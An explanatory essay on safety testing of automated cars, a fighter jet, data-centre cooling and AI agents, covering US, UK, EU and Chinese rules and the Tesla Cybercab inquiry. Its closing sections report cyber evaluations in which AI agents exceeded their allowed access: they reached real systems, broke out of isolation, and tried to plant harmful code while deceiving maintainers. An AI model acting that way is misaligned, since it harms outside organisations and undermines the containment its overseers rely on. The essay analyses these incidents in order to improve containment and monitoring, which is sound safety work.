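In December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to make every company testing a developmental automated driving system on public roads submit a safety self-assessment. NHTSA would then judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including its monitoring of safety drivers. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require an application for each test and to have experts review it before granting a permit.

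NHTSA invited companies to publish self-assessments covering 12 subjects but did not evaluate them. Sixteen companies had published one by November 2019. The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019) quotes an NTSB investigator who found some detailed, while others "read like marketing brochures". In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his Senate testimony as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) pointed out that NHTSA's guidance merely encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the driver's attention was reasonable and appropriate.

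Under the recommendation, Arizona's application would have required a plan for inattentive drivers and measures to prevent crashes or make them less severe. Uber had one driver in each car, rarely checked its driver videos, and did not let its ADS brake hard just to soften an impact. An expert reviewer would have had good reason to question all three. But the recommendation did not specifically require companies to list the safety functions they had limited or switched off, so a reviewer might not have learned about the one-second delay.

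NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports mandatory. It replied that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to promote transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more consensus and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable.

NHTSA had a point, because no standard test could show whether a car's perception was good enough. Sumwalt acknowledged this difficulty and proposed judging each company's safeguards as a whole. A regulator can ask whether the factory automatic emergency braking (AEB) is on, or who checks that the safety driver is watching the road, without an agreed measure of perception. NHTSA's reply was a better argument against grading the software than against reviewing the test plan.

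The NTSB did not accept the reply and repeated its request in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*. The table combines the NTSB's status list, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (updated on 21 April 2026), with closure dates from its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require self-assessments before testing | Open, unacceptable response |
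| NHTSA | Evaluate them and check the safeguards | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing risk | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have experts review applications before granting permits | Open, awaiting response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Encourage all states to do what the NTSB asked of Arizona | Closed December 2020 |
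| Uber's self-driving unit | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

The NTSB had asked for replies within 90 days, so Arizona's was more than six years overdue by April 2026. Closing the fifth recommendation doesn't mean the states adopted such reviews, because the association could only encourage them to do so. The NTSB still finds that many states have no risk-management requirements for testing.

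### Rules for a supervised test

Suppose a company wants to test an ordinary car that it has fitted with its own automated driving system. A safety driver will supervise, and the factory automatic emergency braking will be turned off.

US federal rules would not normally require the company to get permission for the test. According to the NTSB, test vehicles built without a steering wheel or other conventional controls typically need an exemption from NHTSA, but conventional cars with added sensors and computers typically don't. Federal rules also don't require a safety case or a plan for managing the test's risks.

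NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes. These reports can be detailed. AutoGuide describes one about a Tesla Cybercab that drove into a water-filled pothole at 5 mph. But if a safety driver stops the car just short of a pedestrian, the company has no crash to report, even though the event should make a regulator question the test. Reports can also come late. ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) mentions a separate federal investigation into why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes promptly.

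Federal law restricts disabling safety equipment only when a federal standard requires that equipment. No standard required AEB when Uber switched off Volvo's system. Once the AEB mandate takes effect, in 2029 or perhaps 2031, a company that disables AEB for a test might break this law. This is uncertain because the standard allows AEB to deactivate automatically in some situations.

Washington, D.C. allows testing only with a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026). A bill before its council would add a driverless testing stage and cap the number of automated vehicles at 800. Texas, by contrast, requires neither a human driver nor a driving licence while an automated system is engaged, according to Volný's Czech article *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026). A 2025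 law requires companies to get state authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a driver, but it isn't aimed at supervised tests.

California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and permit holders must report collisions. A state that issues permits can also restrict them. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of the company's cars entered active construction zones. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports that the department called this an "imminent hazard", and that Waymo then suspended freeway service nationwide. The department could impose the ban without waiting for a serious injury or proving that the cars had a defect.

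In Britain, the government's code of practice for trials is guidance and doesn't create a permit system. Under the code, a trained driver or operator, who may be outside the vehicle, should be ready to take control. The company should also prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version. PAS 1881, described earlier, covers modifications to the vehicle, so it addresses the disabled AEB more directly than the US rules do, but compliance is voluntary unless a landowner, insurer or other partner requires it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, provides for the authorisation of vehicles that can drive without human monitoring and for independent investigation of incidents.

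Carmakers in the EU need official approval, called type approval, before they sell a vehicle, and may need approval again if they later change an approved function. UN Regulation No. 157 sets requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which hand control back to a driver when necessary. Volný notes that such rules cover far less than driverless travel in a city. Prototypes usually run under separate national permissions instead of type approval.

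In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to get approval before using software updates to test and improve driver assistance on customers' cars. This restricts the kind of customer testing that Tesla does in the United States. It also gives officials a chance to object before an update changes how thousands of cars behave.

### Tests that count as driver assistance

A company can sometimes avoid rules for automated driving because its test car has a driver. Tesla's guide for emergency services states that Cybercabs with steering wheels and pedals are usually test vehicles and operate at "Level 2", the industry's term for driver assistance that a human must constantly supervise. According to AutoGuide, Tesla uses these cars with test drivers in states where it has no permit for driverless operation. The test cars' crashes appear in the federal data alongside those of customers'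 cars.

The label is accurate in that a human is supervising, but the test is meant to develop a car that needs no supervision. The risk to a pedestrian depends on how the software behaves and how well the driver watches it, not on the automation level the company chooses.

A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would not close this gap. It would require developers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. But Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the bill leaves out Level 2 vehicles, an omission he called the "Level 2 Loophole".

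According to Smart Cities Dive, the draft SELF DRIVE Act would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases and would stop states and cities from regulating vehicles that have a safety case on file. A company's own certificate could then replace a state's permit, which might leave the public less protected in places that already review tests. A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, and The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later vote.

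### The Cybercab inquiry

The dispute over Tesla's Cybercab shows what happens when a regulator checks a vehicle only after it is on the road. In the United States, NHTSA sets safety standards and carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet them. Under prior approval, a carmaker would need an authority's agreement before putting the vehicle on the road.

Tesla certified that the Cybercab met every applicable standard, although the car has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Under the braking standard, "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA opened its inquiry on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla's service began, and estimated that the inquiry covered about 1,000 vehicles.

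A week later, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that some standards don't apply to a car with no human driver. In one of the requests, NHTSA asks which standards Tesla thinks don't apply. By law, a company may not issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. The legal question is therefore whether Tesla could properly certify the car, which is different from whether the car drives safely.

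Another question in the order is whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car and then removed them. If so, Tesla might have broken the ban on disabling required safety equipment. A test car with its AEB switched off raises a similar problem, since in both cases the car on the road no longer has the equipment it had when someone checked it.

Tesla's original deadline for responding to NHTSA about the Cybercab's safety was 30 September. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla answered, but its public response is one sentence stating that the whole file is confidential (Rivers 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). NHTSA's chief counsel reviews confidentiality requests and could require a public version. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* adds that the agency has so far not found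 that the car breaks any standard.

The regulator's inquiry into whether the Cybercab was legal was still open after 13 November, when Tesla began taking orders from invited private buyers. Texas had 45 registered Cybercabs at the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times. By mid-November about 573 were on the road in Austin, as International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026) reports, and Tesla had started a service in Dallas. Koopman had predicted in International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* that resolving the dispute could take years, during which Tesla could keep operating.

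Zoox certified its own vehicle in 2022 but later took the other route and obtained an exemption from parts of eight standards. In return, it had to remove or cover its claims that the vehicle fully complied. It can also deploy no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Tesla's route has no such limit. A company that asks permission therefore faces a restriction that its less cautious competitor avoids, at least until the regulator acts.

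However, prior approval would not necessarily have revealed bad driving software. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) explains that when NHTSA decides on exemptions, it focuses on the vehicle's performance, such as whether it stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal, and does not assess the overall safety of the driving system. An authority could therefore approve the brakes without checking whether the software recognises a pedestrian in time to use them.

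NHTSA is rewriting several standards that assume a human driver, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but it stressed in its announcement of the inquiry that the existing standards remain in force until the rewrite is finished. If the new standards permit cars without pedals, the Cybercab dispute may matter less for future vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, a project that is more important for the safety of tests.

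### Did anyone ask the pedestrian?

People in drug trials normally have to give informed consent, which means they learn the risks and can refuse or leave. Elaine Herzberg had no such choice about Uber's test, and a pedestrian can't realistically avoid every street where a prototype might drive. A safety driver at least accepts the job and receives training and pay.

The usual objection to requiring every road user's consent is that all driving imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them, and that one person could veto road testing and make it impossible. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that a company may impose any risk it likes. Society accepts ordinary driving partly because it comes with rules about licences, speed and working brakes, and because most people benefit from it.

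Under US federal rules for medical research, an ethics board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. "Minimal" means roughly no greater than the risks of daily life. These rules generally don't apply to a company that tests cars with its own money, but they suggest a reasonable standard: a test done without other road users' consent should add no more risk than ordinary traffic.

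In the earlier safety case, which used invented figures, the test had 0.1 expected collisions over 20,000 miles with AEB off and 0.02 with it on. Human drivers in Michigan have about 300 crashes per 100 million miles, or 0.06 over the same distance. In this example, disabling a single safety function makes the test riskier than ordinary driving instead of less risky. A real comparison would also have to consider how severe the collisions were.

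Public decisions can partly replace individual consent. A city council can hold hearings, limit the number of cars and decide where they may drive, and residents can vote against its members. This works only if people know what they are being exposed to. Residents can't tell from a permit that mentions only "automated vehicle testing" that the company has switched off the car's emergency braking. Majority approval is also less convincing if most of the risk falls on people who walk at night while most of the benefit goes to passengers.

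### The cost of delay

Some people defend quick testing with the argument, mentioned earlier, that delay costs lives. US road crashes killed 36,560 people in 2018.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Kalra and Groves compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they modelled, releasing the cars earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

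If cars that are 10% safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would prevent about 1% of deaths, or roughly 370 a year. Over five years, waiting to release them would lead to about 1,800 more deaths. If the cars improve just as quickly after an early release, and people adopt them just as readily, releasing them early must save more lives than waiting.

The conclusion depends heavily on those two conditions. Suppose early crashes cause a backlash that delays public adoption of the much better cars by a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive a tenth of all miles would save about 3,300 lives a year, so the delay would lose more lives than the five years of early release had saved.

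The estimate also assumes the cars are known to be 10% safer, but as explained earlier, demonstrating even a 20% improvement could take billions of miles. If the cars are instead 10% more dangerous, the same early release would cause about 370 additional deaths a year.

Even if the whole argument is accepted, it doesn't justify removing safeguards during tests. Kalra and Groves compared dates for releasing cars that are already safer than human drivers, not for testing prototypes. The benefit of removing a safeguard is also limited to the time it saves, and doesn't include all the lives that automated cars might eventually save.

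In the earlier example, interruptions by AEB took up about 0.025% of the driving time, or about two hours over a year-long programme. At 370 lives saved a year, launching two hours sooner would save about 0.09 lives. If the programme covered a million miles, switching off AEB would cause about four extra collisions. If even one in 40 such collisions was fatal, switching it off would cause more deaths than it prevented. The benefit of switching it off would be larger if the interruptions deprived the developer of data that it couldn't get any other way.

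Removing a safeguard to avoid delays can also cause them. After the Tempe crash, Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads for nine months.

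## Aircraft, industrial plant and software agents

A car in a city can hit a stranger within a second or two, and even an emergency stop can cause a crash. Other learned controllers work under different conditions, so a choice that is sensible for a car may be wrong for them. For each case below, it helps to ask which safety functions stayed on, what the developers limited, who could intervene, and how exposure grew.

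### A fighter jet flown by learned agents

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified so that experimental software can fly it. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it to test software agents for air combat. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the agents went from simulated dogfights to the real aircraft in less than three years and first flew it in December 2022.

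The team then increased the risk in steps. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 flights up to September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. In these, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their combined closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, roughly the time left in Tempe when Uber's system registered an emergency. A pilot could hardly have corrected a sudden turn towards the other aircraft in that time, so safety at that distance must have depended mainly on limits and planning.

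Two pilots were on board and could disengage the agent independently of its software. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the pilots monitored the systems, switched between agents, and never had to take over. Kohler claims only that no pilot used the safety switch during the dogfights. He gives no count of automatic disengagements, which would better measure how often the agents reached a limit.

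Even the broader claim is weak evidence. By the rule of three, 21 flights without a takeover show only that pilots would need to take over on fewer than about one flight in seven. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so no single version of the agents flew often enough to build up a record.

The team had less need of such a record because the aircraft has a safety trip system, which disconnects experimental software when the aircraft reaches a set limit. An official quoted by AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, says this design lets the team update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. The Simplex architecture uses the same idea.

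The limits concern the aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, loads and attitudes in which it can fly safely. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) lists many of them for a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network, including limits on angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), load factor and roll rate. By tuning a safety filter, the researchers kept the simulated aircraft within these limits while it avoided collisions and stayed inside a permitted area.

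*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights of a similar filter on the real aircraft in September 2024. The filter blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller and completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. Because a human was flying, the result is not direct evidence about learned agents. But having a person push against the limits is a good way to test a safety function before anyone relies on it. A car developer could have a person drive at dummies on a track and record whether the AEB stops the car.

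### What controlled airspace provides

The flights took place over Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the military can keep other traffic away. Nearly everyone at risk was a trained volunteer who knew that software was flying one of the aircraft, whereas Elaine Herzberg did not know she was part of a test. The pilot of the other F-16 could also break off the fight.

An aircraft thousands of feet up can also often recover from a bad manoeuvre, much like the quadcopter that Amodei and colleagues describe, while a car at 45 mph may have only 20 metres in which to do so. Supervision is probably easier too, because a dogfight is short and demanding, whereas Uber's driver was on her 74th trip around the same route. In May 2024, the Secretary of the Air Force flew in the front seat, according to Air Force News Service's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*,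 so even the first prominent passenger was informed.

However, the flights did not test the hardest part of driving, which is recognising what is nearby and predicting what it will do. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A does not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. Its agents presumably received the other aircraft's position as data instead of having to recognise the aircraft themselves. False alarms and missed hazards come mostly from recognition and prediction, so the flights offer little guidance on how long emergency braking should wait before acting. A planned successor programme will use F-16s with operational equipment, which should reintroduce some of these problems.

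### Learned control of cooling plant

Google handed control of its data centre cooling to a learned system more gradually. In 2016, the system recommended settings for the cooling plant, and human operators decided whether to apply them. ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI* reports that the company first tried the technology on 1% of its servers, then on a double-digit percentage. The operators eventually found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, and Google let the software control the cooling directly.

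Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain what happens every five minutes:

1. The software reads thousands of sensors and predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature.
2. It discards actions that it is unsure about or that break the operators' safety constraints.
3. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre.
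4. The local control system checks that action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

If the software breaks a constraint, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also end the software's control at any time, and the ordinary rules then take over smoothly.

Google kept all these safety functions on and limited the controller, confining it to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed. Uber, by contrast, limited a safety function, its emergency braking. Limiting the controller reduces performance. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that Google's limits gave up some energy savings, and in a data centre the company itself pays for the lost performance through a higher electricity bill.

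When autonomous control began, efficiency was 12% above the plant's historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% above that level. Because the comparison is with the plant's own past, other changes may account for some of the gain. The evidence for Google's better-known claim, a 40% cut in cooling energy in 2016, is even weaker. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

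Experts disagree on what to call Google's method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) because it may have been a form of predictive control. Either way, neural networks chose the actions based on what they had learned, so the safety problem is the same.

### Exploring with the safeguards on

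*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented trial from this period, which took place outside Google's own buildings. A learned controller ran the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. The building's own control system could modify any action, and operators could switch back to the ordinary controller.

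The controller could check the limits on its actions directly, but it had to predict whether an action would break a limit on a later reading, such as a water temperature. It did this with several neural networks and allowed an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is their average prediction, σ is how much their predictions differ, α sets how cautious the controller is, and u is the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 8°C and α is 2. If the networks predict 7.2°C with a spread of 0.3, the sum is 7.8 and the action is allowed. If the spread is 0.5, the sum is 8.2 and the controller rejects the action, although the average prediction is the same. The rule keeps the controller away from actions that it knows little about, and relaxes as the data improve.

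The controller also explored by sometimes favouring an action whose effect on energy use was uncertain, but only among those that had passed the check. Luo and colleagues needed this exploration because the ordinary controller had chosen nearly the same actions throughout its logs. Networks trained on those logs often based their predictions only on the weather and the building's state, regardless of the proposed action. The logs therefore could not show what a different action would do, which is also the main weakness of shadow mode. The researchers got this data by letting the controller act, without switching off any protection.

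The learned and ordinary controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. It broke the limits on sensor readings about as often as the ordinary controller. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and some combinations of limits left no permitted action until engineers revised them. A constraint can be wrong in the same way as an automatic emergency braking threshold, but here the team had time to discuss it with the building's managers.

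### Later deployments

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that ran in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. It learned only from past operating data, so it did no exploring. The operator first let it control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. While it controlled four, the other seven ran as usual and could presumably have made up for some of its mistakes. Car developers can't phase in a steering controller this way, because a car's steering can't be divided into separate units.

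The controller ran for about 2,000 hours, improved the efficiency of the cooling units by 14% to 21%, and broke no temperature limit. By the rule of three, this puts an upper bound of about one a month on the rate of violations. The largest savings are less certain than they look, because Zhan and colleagues compared autumn runs with the ordinary controller's performance in May. In their small test room, which had 22 servers, some rival learning methods used less energy but let the air get too warm, so operators were right to be careful.

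Companies have since reported more deployments. Benitez (2026), in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, writes that Equinix, which runs data centres for other businesses, uses learned airflow control at several sites and saves 900 MWh a year at one in Frankfurt. A gateway checks each recommendation, blocks any that would take the site outside its safe range, and feeds each rejection back to the model so that it learns to avoid similar recommendations. Equinix doesn't publish how it measured the saving. Meta cut the energy used by supply fans in one region by 20% and water use by 4% in an earlier pilot, described in *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024).

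Independent reviewers remain cautious. Uptime Institute warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that such savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments lags behind the algorithms. These doubts concern savings more than safety, but a developer who reports only successful sites could hide failures in either.

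*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes much the same stages as road testing: simulation, tests with real hardware, shadow mode, and then supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant. Cooling suits this approach unusually well because temperatures usually take minutes to become dangerous and the ordinary controller is a proven fallback. A power grid, or a chemical reactor that can run out of control, might have neither advantage, so success with cooling doesn't show that learned control is safe in industry generally.

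### Why evaluators switch off an AI agent's safeguards

A software agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers and government institutes test how well these agents can attack computer systems before the agents are released. The tests usually take place in a simulated network, where the agent has to find a hidden piece of information.

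Released models have filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. Evaluators often turn them off, because a blocked attempt shows that the filter worked but not what the model could have done. AEB censors road test results in the same way, but the censoring is more severe here because a good filter would stop nearly every run. Evaluators also need to know what the model can do without filters, both to decide how strong the filters should be and because an attacker might one day find a way around them.

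The case for disabling a safeguard is stronger for software agents than for cars, because an evaluator can't easily reconstruct a long attack from its first blocked step, while a car developer can usually reconstruct what the controller would have done in the second after automatic emergency braking acted. But once the filters are off, isolation from real systems has to prevent most of the harm that they would have prevented. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that their evaluations had not been properly contained.

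### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 tests in July 2026 to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. It tested seven models with the developers' classifiers off. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software, separated them from the institute's other systems.

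AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but said that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

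Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes that the sandbox held. But it protected the institute, not outsiders. The person who rejected the code was in effect the last safeguard, and nobody had asked them to take part in a test.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July. AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of that alert, which came from general security monitoring because the institute had nothing designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. Errors in some tasks made them look impossible to solve as intended, which may have encouraged the agents to look elsewhere. The errors can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way when they could have solved the task properly.

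AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. More capable agents could do more with the same connection, so exposure grew without anyone deciding to increase it. The institute has since begun to add finer network controls, real-time monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable, and its evaluators must now justify internet access each time. These measures keep isolation partly in place instead of disabling it, and evaluators should lose little data if agents can still download the tools they need.

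### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic believed that its agents had no internet access and told them so, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company. After reviewing 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. In the most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so that it was publicly available.

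The classifiers and usual monitoring were off, but the models still had their safety training. Telling them that everything was simulated probably weakened that protection, since a model is less likely to leave a target alone if it treats the target as fictional. When signs appeared that the targets were real, one of the three models continued, another reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

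The first incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it saw the first signs, and promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on outside companies. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, also reports a temporary halt in training and organisational changes.

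Anthropic had started its review because of a different failure at OpenAI. OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Checking that the connections were closed would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it might not have prevented OpenAI's, because there the models under test defeated the isolation.

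### Comparing the cases

| | Car on a city street | X-62A | Data-centre cooling | Agent with live internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | A second or two | About a second at closest range | Usually minutes or longer | Seconds to days, possibly unnoticed |
| Reversibility | Deaths and injuries are permanent | Deaths and injuries are permanent | Usually reversible, though equipment may fail | Systems can be repaired, but stolen data can't be recalled |
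| Safe fallback | Hard braking, which is usually but not always safe | Pilots take over, often with height to recover | The ordinary controller | Ending the run, which doesn't undo earlier actions |
| Outsiders exposed | Anyone on the street | Very few | Mainly customers and occupants | Potentially anyone online |

The danger of a test depends on more than how quickly things can go wrong. The jets were as few seconds from disaster as Uber's car, but they had trained crews and almost no bystanders. Cooling is easy to test safely in nearly every respect, so its developers could keep all their safety functions and still learn what they needed. Testing an agent without filters in a sealed network resembles testing a car on a closed course with its automatic emergency braking off. If the network is connected to the internet, the test is more like driving that car on a public street. An evaluator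 who assumes the network is sealed without checking may be running the second kind of test.

### Where the road analogy fails

A car can hurt only the people near it, so a developer can limit the harm by capping its mileage and speed. Capping the number of runs limits the harm from a software agent much less, because one run can affect many systems at once. In Anthropic's case, a single run led to code running on 15 systems. Limiting what each run can reach makes more sense, for example by allowing connections only to approved addresses.

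Failures of software agents are also less independent than those of test cars. Suppose each of 100 runs has a 1% chance of reaching a real system. The expected number of failures is one if the runs are independent. It is still one if the 1% is the chance that they all share a faulty network setting, but then there is a 1% chance of up to 100 failures together. Four of Anthropic's six runs affected the same organisation, in the same exercise. In the UK tests, later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. Cars with the same software share its faults too, but one test car doesn't normally leave anything on the road that changes how the next one drives.

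The statistical methods for road testing assume that somebody notices the harm. A fatal crash is hard to miss, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions. Until July, Anthropic's evaluations would have appeared to have a clean record. An evaluator has to search the logs for failures before treating such a record as evidence, and a company that expands its testing in small steps has to repeat the search before each step.

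People also can't supervise software agents the way a safety driver supervises a car, because nobody can read 141,006 runs as they happen. They need automatic monitors that can pause an agent and show them what it was about to do. Pausing an agent in a simulated network is usually harmless, unlike stopping a car suddenly in traffic, so false alarms do much less harm. By the threshold rule, evaluators should let these monitors act on weaker evidence than hard braking in a car requires.
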